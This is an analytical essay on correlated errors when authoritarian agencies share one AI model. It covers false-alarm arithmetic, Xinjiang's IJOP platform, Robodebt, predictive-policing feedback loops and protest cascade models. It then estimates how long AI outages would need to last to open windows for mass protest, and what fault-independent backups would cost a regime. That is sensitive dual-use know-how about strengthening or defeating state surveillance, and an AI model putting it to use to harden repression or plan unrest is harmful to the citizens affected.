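Suppose Lin waits for a delivery van outside the complaints office on three mornings, and the surveillance model flags her for loitering. The alert goes into her police file, and the police model raises her risk rating. Because of the rating, two officers search her shop. They find nothing, but the police system records the search. When she applies to renew her permit, the licensing model recommends refusal because she has a history with the police.

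| Step | Who could catch the mistake? | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alert | An officer who watches the video | The police receive only the model's description, which leaves out the van |
| Risk rating | A police analyst or a second model | Both see the same description, and a copy of the first model may repeat its mistake even with the video |
| Search | The officers in her shop | They find nothing, but the rating stays and the search becomes part of her history |
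| Permit | A clerk who asks the police what she did | The police cite the rating and the search, which both came from the alert |

The search is the best chance to correct the mistake, because it is the only step that produces new evidence. To challenge the refusal, Lin has to go back to the complaints office, where the camera will record her again.

Buying the police a different model would not be enough. If Qwen received only the sentence about loitering, it would probably raise her rating too, and a careful detective might do the same. A useful second judgment must rest on separate evidence, such as the video or a conversation with Lin. It must also come from a different judge, because a model checking another tends to approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

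### When three agencies agree

Suppose 10 million people live in a province and 1,000 of them are organising against the government. A model flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 900 organisers, but it also flags about 100,000 innocent people, or about 111 for every organiser it finds.

The table shows what happens if surveillance, police and licensing offices each check everyone. In the fourth row, a tenth of each office's false alarms come from a blind spot all three share, and their other errors are independent.

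| Arrangement | Innocent people flagged | Targets found | Share of flagged people who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks, all must agree | 10 | 729 | 98.6% |
| Three independent checks, two must agree | 2,980 | 972 | 25% |
| Three checks that repeat one model's judgment | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| Three partly independent checks, all must agree | 10,000 | 729 | 7% |

The first row comes from multiplying the rates, which gives 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.01³ = 0.000001, or one in a million. An official who opens a flagged person's file sees that three agencies agree, whether their checks are independent or copied. The person is almost certainly a target if the checks are independent, but almost certainly innocent if they are copied.

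Only the totals can show whether a second agency is judging cases independently or repeating the first agency's judgment. If each agency checked only the people the previous one had flagged, an independent second agency would clear about 98% of them. If it cleared nobody, either the first agency's list was nearly perfect or the second agency was repeating its judgment. A ministry that rewarded agencies for agreeing would discourage the disagreements that could reveal the problem.

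The copied checks find 171 more targets than three independent checks that must all agree, so a ruler who cared only about catching opponents might prefer the copied checks. But requiring any two of three independent checks to agree would find even more targets than the copied checks, with far fewer false alarms.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

The closest real example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live. It combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, petrol stations and electricity meters, and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a technical analysis of a November 2017 version of the app those officials used.

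The platform predates the use of foundation models in policing. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, but from the app, much of it appeared to follow simple rules. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the system prompted officials to investigate. Xinjiang therefore provides evidence about how officials treat a computer's alerts, but not about the mistakes a foundation model would make.

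According to *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, a leaked Communist Party document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training", the official term for political education camps. They criminally detained another 706 and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They were "temporarily unable" to detain a further 5,508.

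These outcomes account for all but 419 people, and the bulletin has no category for people whom officials cleared. The exact remainder is uncertain because some of the bulletin's local figures don't add up to its totals. But officials probably cleared few people that week, if any.

Officials had trouble checking some people because they had moved away or used phones registered in other names. ICIJ's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019) calls such cases "risks within risks". It instructs officials to put people in "concentrated training" if they cannot yet rule out suspicion, so the human check defaulted to detention when officials were in doubt.

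Officials also had to enter people they considered unreliable into the platform so that it could keep monitoring them. The app listed 36 types of people who needed special attention. One type was anyone who had already been through political education, so the state's earlier suspicion of a person could become a reason to suspect them again.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) gives examples from a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture. Officials sent one man to a camp because police had held him for 15 days in 2014 for carrying a knife. They detained another person whose lost identity card had been used by somebody else. Government reports show that officials also used the platform's data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, so a flag used in policing could also affect administrative decisions about the same person.

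Whether these cases were errors depends on the platform's purpose. Chinese authorities claimed that it targeted criminals with precision. Yet officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the detentions on the list, and did not accuse even those people of violence. Human Rights Watch concludes that the vast majority of the people flagged were detained for lawful behaviour. If the purpose was to target criminals, these were false positives. But the rules flagged behaviour that officials had chosen, so a more accurate model with the same instructions would have flagged many of the same people.

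An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas led colleagues to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. Later, officials were exhausted and rarely marked anyone as suspicious. When the system lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in his fields and, if he said yes, recorded that all was well. This is one person's account, but it suggests that human reviewers can either confirm or dismiss suspicions without evidence.

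### How police records can feed on themselves

Police data can mislead a model even if every entry is true, because officers find crimes only where they look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a mathematical model of one officer and two areas.

Imagine an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning, someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of that area's colour.

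Suppose a police visit to area A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to area B does so 11% of the time. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, B would get 52% of them. In the long run B gets all of them, because patrols in B produce more records, which lead to still more patrols there, while A's record grows ever more slowly as officers rarely visit. If crime is equally common in both areas, chance and the starting records determine how patrols are divided. When each area starts with one recorded crime, every final split is equally likely.

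Reports from residents weaken the loop, since they don't depend on where the officer went. If these reports and the officer's discoveries have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of the patrols, which is close to the correct share. Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the officer's discoveries. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the police would discard 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in B. In their simulations, this largely corrected the bias.

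These results concern patrols, not ratings of individuals, and assume that both officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Political policing may be harder to correct, because residents have good reason to report a burglary but much less reason to report a neighbour's private opinions. Lin's file also has a fault that the urn lacks, since the search of her shop counts against her even though the officers found nothing. The urn gains a ball only when the officer finds a crime.

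### Three years of complaints about Robodebt

A systematic error can survive for years even when courts and newspapers are free to expose it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. It estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their income over the year. This created false debts for people who worked irregular hours, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

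For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and honestly claim benefits for the other half. Averaging the year's income would show A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden income while on benefits. Anyone who repeated the calculation from the same tax record would get the same wrong answer. Payslips for each fortnight would reveal the mistake.

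The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept using income averaging alone to raise debts until November 2019. During those three years, regulators held several inquiries and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the government continued to use it on other people.

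Protective information was also lost. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes markers on some vulnerable people's files that were meant to exclude them from the scheme or get them extra help. The markers often lapsed, which left those people subject to the scheme. Private debt collectors then pursued some of them.

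Robodebt affected more than 440,000 people, and total redress has reached about A$2.4 billion. The Independent reports that the royal commission revealed officials had continued the scheme despite knowing it was unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accuses ministers of ignoring warnings for almost five years, though it comes from the rival party that replaced them.

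Robodebt relied on a simple formula, which critics could explain in a sentence. A flaw in a foundation model would usually be harder to demonstrate, especially for someone who cannot see her own file. Robodebt ended only after a Federal Court ruling, and a class action helped victims recover money. Lin would probably have neither remedy. An authoritarian leader could cancel a bad system without waiting for a court, but he would first have to learn about the fault and decide that it mattered.

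### The dilemma of where to set the alarm

A state could try to reduce false alarms by flagging only people with very high risk scores, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026) that it would then miss real threats. Lowering the threshold would catch more opponents but also punish more innocent people, which would cause a backlash. The paper calls this trade-off the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

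The province of 10 million illustrates the trade-off. Assume that targets' and innocent people's risk scores follow two bell curves with the same spread.

| Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | About 700 |
| Medium, as before | 100,000 | 900 |
| Low | 500,000 | About 975 |

Moving from the medium to the low threshold finds about 75 more targets at the cost of 400,000 more false alarms.

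Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot remove this dilemma because active dissidents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. They expect regimes to tighten controls at sensitive moments and then loosen them abruptly when the public reacts, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy. Years of strict controls led to nationwide protests in November 2022, and Beijing relaxed most of the rules on 7 December.

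The claim that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events is too strong. At any given level of accuracy, there is still a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, but a better model can reduce both, and independent checks can reduce false alarms from 100,000 to ten. The argument that people adapt is more convincing, because a model that was accurate last year may not recognise this year's slang.

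Zero-Covid is also an imperfect example. Beijing changed a whole public health policy under economic strain, and many grievances were about lockdowns that would have been unpopular even if every health code had been correct. The authorities also kept pursuing protesters while they relaxed the health rules. Agencies that share a model can likewise loosen one control without loosening another if each sets its own threshold. If they also share a threshold, a single change to it could produce more searches, deleted posts and refused permits on the same day.

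### Does fear require accuracy?

Repression may work even with many false positives. One former Xinjiang resident told Human Rights Watch that people were scared because they did not know which apps or websites the authorities had banned. Many others avoided saying anything substantial to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. Because the rules were vague, they avoided more than any list of banned words could have covered.

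These interviews show that fear changed some people's behaviour, but not how many people it affected or how long it lasted. They also cannot separate fear of the platform from fear of the camps, which held up to a million people by credible estimates. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that people may censor themselves far beyond the state's actual ability to watch them. But they expect this effect to be fragile, because people who see the system fail may lose their fear and become angry.

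Fear makes people obey only if punishment depends at least partly on what they do. In the example, the model flags 1% of innocent people and 90% of targets, so someone who starts organising against the government becomes 90 times as likely to be flagged. Keeping quiet is still much safer, despite the 100,000 false alarms. But if officials fill quotas by arresting people at random, obeying protects people less, so they have less reason to do it.

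Who suffers from the errors probably matters too. In Xinjiang they fell mainly on Turkic Muslims, a minority the state was already harshly repressing. The zero-Covid rules restricted people across the country, including many who had never opposed the government. A regime may survive a very high error rate within one isolated group, yet face protests over a lower rate that affects everyone.

A regime can also survive with inaccurate technology if it is willing to use enough violence. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Iran's street cameras failed to stop women from defying the hijab law, and that the government survived mass protests in January 2026 by killing large numbers of people. Even with the cameras, the government still had to rely on armed men.

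### Harm to citizens and damage to the regime

An error that ruins someone's life may do the regime little harm. If Lin loses her permit, her income goes with it, but the state loses only one small shop's taxes and can easily ignore any complaint she makes. The regime suffers more when errors are numerous enough to overwhelm its officers, change how the public behaves or distort what its leaders know.

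The easiest effect of false alarms to estimate is the time officers spend on them. If each investigation takes ten hours, checking 100,000 innocent people takes a million hours, or a year's work for about 560 officers. At Pei's estimated ratio, a population of 10 million would have 430 to 710 political police, so the false alarms could occupy most or all of them for a year. After three independent checks, four officers could investigate everyone still flagged.

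Officials in Xinjiang faced a similar burden. According to Human Rights Watch, one complained that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red. The app scored officials on their work, and as part of the wider campaign, the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. Treating officials this way may weaken their loyalty to the state.

False alarms can make people distrust a regime they would otherwise have supported. A shopkeeper with no interest in politics may start talking to real opponents after a false alert leads the police to search her shop. The model might later rate her as dangerous and be right, and its records would make the first alert look like a successful prediction.

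Leaders may also learn less about the opposition. Arrest quotas make it look larger than it is, because drunkards appear in the statistics as extremists. Sham checks make it look smaller, because the platform records that officials investigated and found nothing wrong. Such checks in Xinjiang may have spared some villagers from the camps, while giving the officials' superiors false information. Frightened citizens also pretend to be loyal, so that, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, rulers can mistake obedience for support.

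## How long must a breakdown last to open the way for mass protest?

Citizens who only pretend to support their rulers may be waiting for others to protest first. If a breakdown makes protest look safer or more popular than they thought, a small crowd can grow quickly. The breakdown opens the way for mass protest if, before the state repairs its systems or sends in officers, the crowd becomes too large to suppress without consequences the rulers consider unacceptable. There seems to be no published study of how long an AI outage would have to last for that to happen. Judging from models of protest and past crises, a few hours would usually change nothing, while several days could be dangerous for a regime already facing unrest.

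### Why a small change can produce a huge crowd

Protest can spread the way a mutiny does, because each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will join. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses riots as an example. They become safer to join as they grow, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

In one of Granovetter's examples, 100 people have thresholds that average 25 and follow a bell curve. If most thresholds are close to the average, only about six people join. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, nearly all 100 do. The average person is equally cautious in both cases, but the second group has slightly more people who will join early and prompt the rest to follow.

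Nobody can observe these thresholds directly. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people hide their dislike of the government while the opposition looks weak, which is why revolutions surprise even experts. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later.

Kuran scores each person's private opinion, *x*, from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's. *S* is the share of the public that the person expects to side with the opposition, counting influential people more heavily. The person openly supports the opposition if:

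*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition, minus any punishment, and *f* is the same quantity for siding with the government. Each grows with the support for that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as people's public position gets closer to their private one. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with milder objections start to switch to the opposition. The formula leaves out the benefits of a new government because one person has almost no influence on whether there will be one.

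An AI breakdown could change this calculation in two ways. A surveillance failure would raise *F* if people noticed it and expected less punishment. A censorship failure would raise *S* because people would see more opposition than before, even if they did not know that anything had broken.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) argues that East European governments looked invincible because people hid their dislike of them. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* turns the theory into a computer model, in which sweeping cascades occur, but rarely. It examines how the likelihood of a cascade depends on what citizens know about the rest of society, knowledge that censors try to limit.

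### An outage among 10,000 possible protesters

Suppose 10,000 people in Lin's city might join a protest. Their thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 2,500 people and a standard deviation of 1,200. About 400 people are already protesting, and the crowd has stopped growing because too few others have thresholds that low.

When the surveillance system fails, everyone feels slightly safer, so someone who needed a crowd of 2,500 before joining will now join one of 2,400. In each round, people join if the previous round's crowd reached their threshold and go home if it didn't. In Granovetter's simple model, nobody leaves.

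| Round | No repair | Repair after round 5 | Repair after round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 600 | 1,300 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 500 | 2,200 |

Without a repair, the crowd takes seven rounds to grow from 400 to 1,000, but only five more to include almost everyone. A repair after five rounds restores the old thresholds, and the crowd shrinks back towards 400. A repair after seven rounds comes too late, because a crowd of more than about 860 keeps growing even at the old thresholds. In the last column, the crowd passes 8,000 by round 14.

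The time the state has for a repair therefore depends on how fast people learn about the crowd and react. It has about an hour if each round takes ten minutes, and about six days if each round takes a day.

In a more contented city, where thresholds averaged 3,000 instead of 2,500, about 70 people would be protesting before the outage, and even an endless outage would raise that number only to about 100.

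### How crowds in Leipzig informed the public

The East German protests of 1989 show how people can learn from one protest whether to join the next. In June 1953, half a million East Germans rebelled, and the regime crushed them. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) reports that mass demonstrations were unheard of from then until 1989.

On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* Lohmann counts 13 consecutive Monday demonstrations from 25 September. More than 300,000 people marched in the seventh, on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall fell.

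Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, interprets these marches as a way for citizens to show one another what they knew about the regime. Someone who stayed at home one Monday could find out how many others had marched and decide whether to join them the next week. The marches continued into 1991 but gradually died out as people had less to learn from them.

Being in the crowd also made people less afraid. One Leipzig protester quoted in Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* remembers walking into the crowd alone, shouting the marchers' slogan, and seeing police but feeling "no fear".

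People's expectations of each other can affect whether they protest, even if nobody's risk has changed. Lohmann's 1997 article includes a model of ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to overthrow the regime. Each knows only what they themselves would lose by taking part, and joins if the chance that their participation will decide the outcome is high enough to justify that loss. The model has three stable patterns of behaviour. In the first, nobody joins. In the second, each person has a 3.6% chance of joining, and the revolt would succeed about 0.5% of the time. In the third, each has a 28% chance of joining, and the revolt would succeed about 57% of the time.

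If a censorship failure suddenly put forbidden posts on every phone, people might start to expect the third pattern instead of the first. But protest doesn't need such a failure. In Leipzig, the crowds grew while the Stasi was still watching the population closely.

### The race between protesters and the state

Before a protest becomes too large to suppress, people must notice the breakdown, believe it is real, gather and persuade others to join. To prevent this, officials must notice either the breakdown or the crowd, then repair the system or put officers on the streets, whichever is faster.

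The table compares three invented cases, with times in hours. It uses the seven rounds from the earlier example, at an assumed two hours each.

| Step | Surveillance outage in one city | Censorship gap in one city | The same gap in many cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice the outage and believe it | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| The first crowd gathers | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| The crowd grows past the tipping point | 14 | 14 | 14 |
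| **Protesters' total** | **54** | **20** | **20** |
| Officials notice the outage or the crowd | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Enough officers arrive | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| **State's total** | **9** | **16** | **32** |

In the first case, the state wins easily even if the system stays down for a week, because its own staff know about the failure long before the public does. In the second case, people only have to see a call to protest that the censors should have removed. The state still wins, because the police can see a crowd without a model's help and can borrow officers from nearby cities.

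In the third case, the shared model creates the same gap in many cities, so crowds come out in all of them at once. Nearby forces need all their own officers, so reinforcements must come from further away, which leaves the protesters 12 hours to spare. Correlated failure might hurt a state most in this case, since the state could handle any one of these crowds on its own.

A protest in the Iranian town of Abdanan, which had no known connection to an AI failure, shows how fast both sides can move. On 14 November 2026, a bus crash killed 13 oil and gas workers. Three days later, people gathered after one worker's funeral to demand that officials resign. A news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, cited in Bianet's *İran*, reported that the crowd grew from 200 or 300 to 1,000, in a town of about 24,000. Some chanted "Death to the dictator", according to a verified video reported in The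 Times of Israel's *Protesters rally in southwestern Iran after 13 refinery workers killed* (2026).

Special police used tear gas, and residents reported internet disruptions. A human rights group named seven people the authorities had detained. The funeral had already brought the first crowd together, so protesters needed less time to gather, but police were close enough to respond the same day.

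### How long past crises took

The table gives approximate durations for nine crises, measured from the first protest or, in the first two cases, from the loss of normal policing.

| Crisis | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal police strike, 1969 | 16 hours | Looting, until soldiers restored order |
| Police strike in Espírito Santo, Brazil, 2017 | 3 weeks | Looting and more than 100 killings, but no revolt |
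| Nepal, September 2025 | 2 days | The prime minister resigned |
| Romania, December 1989 | 6 days | The dictator fled the capital |
| Czechoslovakia, November 1989 | Under 2 weeks | One-party rule ended |
| Egypt, 2011 | 2.5 weeks | The president resigned |
| Iran, 2025–26 | 12 days until the crackdown | The regime killed thousands and survived |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | 5 weeks | The prime minister fled |
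| East Germany, 1989 | 6.5 weeks | The Berlin Wall opened |

In most of these crises, protest caused the breakdown in control. They show how long crowds took to overcome a working state, but not how long a state must be weakened before crowds form. Only the two police strikes began with a breakdown, and neither led to an attempt to overthrow the government.

When police disappear, crime follows more easily than political protest. A looter can see that the police are gone, act alone and benefit immediately, whereas a protester needs many others to come and agree on a demand. Existing grievances also influence what people do. A provincial police officer was killed in the deadliest clash in Montreal, which was between taxi drivers and a company they were already fighting.

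The strikes took place in democracies, where angry people can wait for an election, so citizens of a dictatorship might use the absence of police differently. But anyone could see that the police had gone, and a failed surveillance model would be much harder to notice. If 16 hours without police led mainly to looting in Montreal, 16 hours without a risk-rating system would probably do even less to open the way for mass protest.

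The other crises moved at very different speeds. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* notes that students in Prague first demonstrated little more than a week after the Wall fell, and that one-party rule was over by the end of the month. They had just watched people in neighbouring countries succeed. In Romania, people in the capital turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu only the day before he fled. *Uncivil Society* reports that many people call his fall a coup rather than a revolution. If they are right, the crowds may have been only partly responsible for it.

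Nepal's government fell fastest, although the country was a democracy. Protesters there were angry about corruption and a government ban on social media platforms. A censorship model that blocked everything when it failed would look much like such a ban to social media users. A breakdown can therefore create a grievance as well as make it easier to act on one.

### When a large crowd is not enough

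Iran's uprising spread to more than 200 cities but still failed. It began on 28 December 2025 over the falling currency and high prices. On 8 January, huge crowds answered a call to protest from Reza Pahlavi, the son of the last shah. The authorities cut internet and phone services and fired on the crowds.

Amnesty International's Iran researcher said security forces killed thousands of people in under 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *US-Israeli war created ‘horrific’ situation for Iranians*. One human rights group has counted 7,007 deaths and another 4,200, and both call their figures minimums. The government acknowledges more than 3,000 deaths but blames terrorists for them. The protests had mostly ended by 16 January, but students started new ones in February.

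The Iranian state did not have to stop the crowds from forming, because its forces were willing to shoot. Regimes differ in what they will accept to stay in power, so a crowd that would bring down one government may not bring down another. If soldiers obey orders to shoot, even a long failure of surveillance and censorship may lead to a massacre instead of a change of government.

The list of crises is also a poor basis for estimating how often protests succeed, because writers remember revolutions better than small crowds that went home. Granovetter's model suggests that such crowds would be common even in a city where a huge riot was possible. Suppose 1% of a large population has a threshold of zero, 1% a threshold of one, and so on up to 99. If 100 of these people meet by chance, there is a 37% chance that nobody is willing to start, and a further 14% chance that exactly one person starts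 and nobody is willing to be second.

### Why many outages would open nothing

Most people would never learn that the police had stopped analysing their data, because the cameras would look the same. If Lin heard a rumour that the risk-rating system was down, she might suspect a trap, and the police would have good reason to deny the rumour.

Even if she believed the rumour, she might fear that the cameras were still recording. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that officers would detain her at a protest and, if they didn't, a 30% chance that they would identify her later. Her total risk of being detained or identified is 44%. An outage that only prevented officers from detaining her at the protest would leave a 30% risk of being identified later, which might still be enough to keep her at home.

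Protesters have good reason to worry about punishment long after the day of a protest. In Iran, the authorities were still arresting people linked to the January protests ten months later, and had executed at least 39. The reports are not evidence that the authorities used footage to identify these people, because they do not specify the method.

Footage helps a state most after an outage, because engineers can run the repaired model on what the cameras recorded. It helps less with a blind spot, because running the same faulty model again would miss the same people, and officials who didn't know about the fault would have no reason to use a different one. Footage is also less useful when people wear masks, and it may be deleted before anyone finds the fault. If a city kept its recordings for 30 days and discovered a fault after 40, footage from the fault's first ten days would be gone.

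An outage can hurt protesters too. If one data centre runs both the censorship system and the city's messaging services, a fire there would stop people from messaging one another about where to meet. A censorship system that blocked everything when it failed would have a similar effect. People could still meet at a church, a university or a funeral, but news of the crowd would spread more slowly, so each round in the earlier example would take longer.

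The outage must also coincide with a grievance that enough people share. China's government is not known to have lost any political control when the Great Firewall and the health codes failed, whereas the protests of November 2022 broke out while the country's surveillance system was working.

### What could happen in weeks of weak detection

A short outage helps people who already know one another or want to march. A model that detects opponents poorly for weeks or months could help new groups form, and the public might notice nothing until those groups acted.

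Suppose a secret group starts with ten members, and each recruits one person every month. The police normally find half the members by the end of each month, so the group stays at ten. If a blind spot means the police find only 10%, the group grows by 80% a month.

| Months of weak detection | Members |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 58 |
| 6 | 340 |

The group has eight extra members after one bad month, too few to threaten a government, but 330 extra after six, perhaps enough to organise the first crowds in several cities. Restoring the old detection rate at that point would only hold the total at 340, so the regime would need a higher rate than before to shrink the group. A few large arrests could achieve that, especially if one member's phone led the police to the others.

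The example probably exaggerates the growth, because informants can join a group that no model has noticed and trust takes time to build. In Leipzig, people had met to pray for peace on Mondays since the early 1980s. Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* explains that church premises gave people relatively safe places to express their anger. The organisers of the 1989 marches therefore had a known place and time to meet, but opponents who found one another during a month of weak surveillance would not.

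### Minutes, hours, days and weeks

The ranges below are inferences from the models and crises in this section. They assume that the breakdown affects surveillance, policing, censorship and administration together, and that the state's officers still obey orders.

| Length | In a calm country | If protests have already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Almost certainly no political effect | Probably no effect, because officers on the spot can continue without the model |
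| Hours | Probably complaints about blocked services, and perhaps some crime | A crowd might outgrow the local police, especially if many cities have crowds at once |
| Days | A small chance of protest, which is higher if the failure creates hardship or exposes widespread anger | The most likely time for a window to open, if people can communicate and reinforcements are slow |
| Weeks | Opponents might start to organise unseen, particularly if officials have not noticed the fault | Protests could spread and recur, but the state has time to bring in troops, so their obedience matters most |

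A longer breakdown gives protesters more chances to gather, and any gathering could grow into a mass protest. Granovetter illustrates this with cities in which each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot. Over ten gatherings, the chance of at least one large riot is 65%, even if nobody has become angrier. If an outage allowed one such gathering a day, an official who saw no riot during a one-day outage could badly underestimate the danger of a ten-day one.

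The range for a breakdown lasting hours is the least certain. In Nepal, a government fell within two days, so a few hours could matter if millions of angry people learned of a failure at the same time. But no case shows that a technical failure of a few hours was enough to start such a crisis.

Opponents who knew when a failure would happen could start a mass protest during a much shorter one. They might have planned a march for the anniversary of a massacre, or found a gap in the censorship model and kept it secret until that day. The first crowd could then gather within minutes, because the public would not have to notice the failure first. Officials would lose their usual advantage of learning about the failure before the public, but they would still have any officers posted for the anniversary.

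## Can a regime afford backups that do not share the same faults?

A backup that restores the state's control within hours gives a protest little time to grow, so it could make even a serious fault politically harmless. China could probably run a second AI model in every province for well under 1% of what it spends on public security. Finding a backup that doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system is harder than paying for one, and rulers also have to trust the people who run it.

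### Four kinds of backup

Suppose Lin's city wants a backup for the model its four offices share. It could keep a second copy of the model, install a model from another developer, keep older software that follows fixed rules, or train people to do the work on paper. The table shows which failures each backup covers.

| Backup | Outage | Faulty update | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same model | Yes, if it has its own site, power and login system | Only if it updates later than the main copy | No |
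| Model from another developer | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if its updates come through another channel | Partly |
| Rule-based software | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if the update doesn't touch it | Only where somebody has written a suitable rule |
| Trained people with paper records | Yes | Yes | Often, if they see the original evidence |

The costs differ just as much.

| Backup | Chips | Staff | Integration | Testing |
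|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | As many as the main copy, to carry the full load | A few more engineers | Little | Practice in switching over |
| Another developer's model | About as many | A second team of engineers | New instructions and data links for every office | Both models on the same cases, after every update |
| Rule-based software | Almost no AI chips | People who keep the rules current | Little if the old system still runs | Old rules against new slang and tactics |
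| Trained people | None | Thousands for some jobs | Printed files, forms and phone lines | Regular drills |

Rule-based software includes watch lists of number plates and lists of banned words. A word list could catch the dialect that the shared model misreads, but only after somebody had added the dialect's words. Rule-based software also makes crude mistakes, as when Henan's firewall blocked thousands of Australian business sites.

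People are the backup most different from the model, but they are too slow for some of the work. Suppose a province's censorship model checks 10 million posts a day and a person can check 2,000. Replacing the model would take 5,000 reviewers, who would cost $75 million a year at $15,000 each. The 400 chips that do this work in the earlier example cost $8 million to buy. A licensing clerk who handles 30 applications a day is much easier to keep in reserve.

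### How much protection does a shared cause remove?

Engineers who design safety equipment often estimate the value of a backup with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The model divides a system's failures into those that affect only that system and those whose cause also disables its backup. Beta, written here as *b*, is the share of failures in the second group.

Suppose each of two systems fails with probability *q*. A common cause disables both with probability *bq*. Each also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − *b*)*q*, and the chance that both do so together is the square of that. Ignoring a tiny overlap, the chance that both fail is:

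*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

The table uses a *q* of 1% and adds a third system for comparison.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two systems fail | All three of three systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 24% | 0.25% | 0.24% |

With a *b* of 10%, the two systems fail together about 11 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If *q* is the share of time that a system is down, the state would be without both for about nine and a half hours a year instead of 53 minutes. A third system would cut that by only about 40 minutes.

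The model assumes that a common cause always disables every system, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. That assumption is too pessimistic if a bad update reaches only some offices. According to a handbook from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, the model is useful mainly where information about common causes is scarce.

Nobody has published a measured *b* for police AI. The international safety standard IEC 61508 estimates *b* with a checklist of 37 questions, which gives values between 0.5% and 10% depending on the equipment and the precautions. The average error correlation of 0.24 between language models would correspond to a *b* of about 24% if errors were rare, but that correlation was measured on test answers. A state would also need a separate *b* for each kind of failure. A second copy in another city might have a *b* of 2% for outages but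 would have one of 100% for blind spots in the original weights.

Using a different supplier does not guarantee a low *b*. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a 1987 checklist by Humphreys that grades equipment on eight topics, including similarity, physical separation, staff training and procedures. The worst grade on every topic gives a *b* of 30%. Raising only the similarity grade from worst to best lowers *b* only to about 27%, because the two systems still share a location, procedures and staff. The checklist's weights come from expert judgement about industrial equipment, so they are only a rough guide for software.

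Equipment designed to be different can still share a fault, as a failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant showed in 1998. The plant had some backup water pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by a steam turbine, so that losing one source of power would not stop them all. Pumps of both kinds failed because of faulty packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. Such cases are uncommon, and the NRC handbook lists none between 2006 and 2020 that involved the main parts of both kinds of pump. Two AI models from rival companies could also share a fault if the same integrator connected both to the police database.

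### The price of a standby model

The invented province from earlier needed 1,200 chips for its four agencies on a normal evening. A full standby would need another 1,200. The table estimates the yearly cost of one such standby for each of mainland China's 31 provinces, regions and province-level cities. The chips cost $20,000 each, as before, and the other figures are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
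|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and buildings | 37,200 chips at $40,000 each with everything around them, replaced every five years | $298 million |
| Electricity | 2 kilowatts per chip all year, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $65 million |
| Engineers | 30 per province, at $60,000 each | $56 million |
| **Total** | | **$419 million** |

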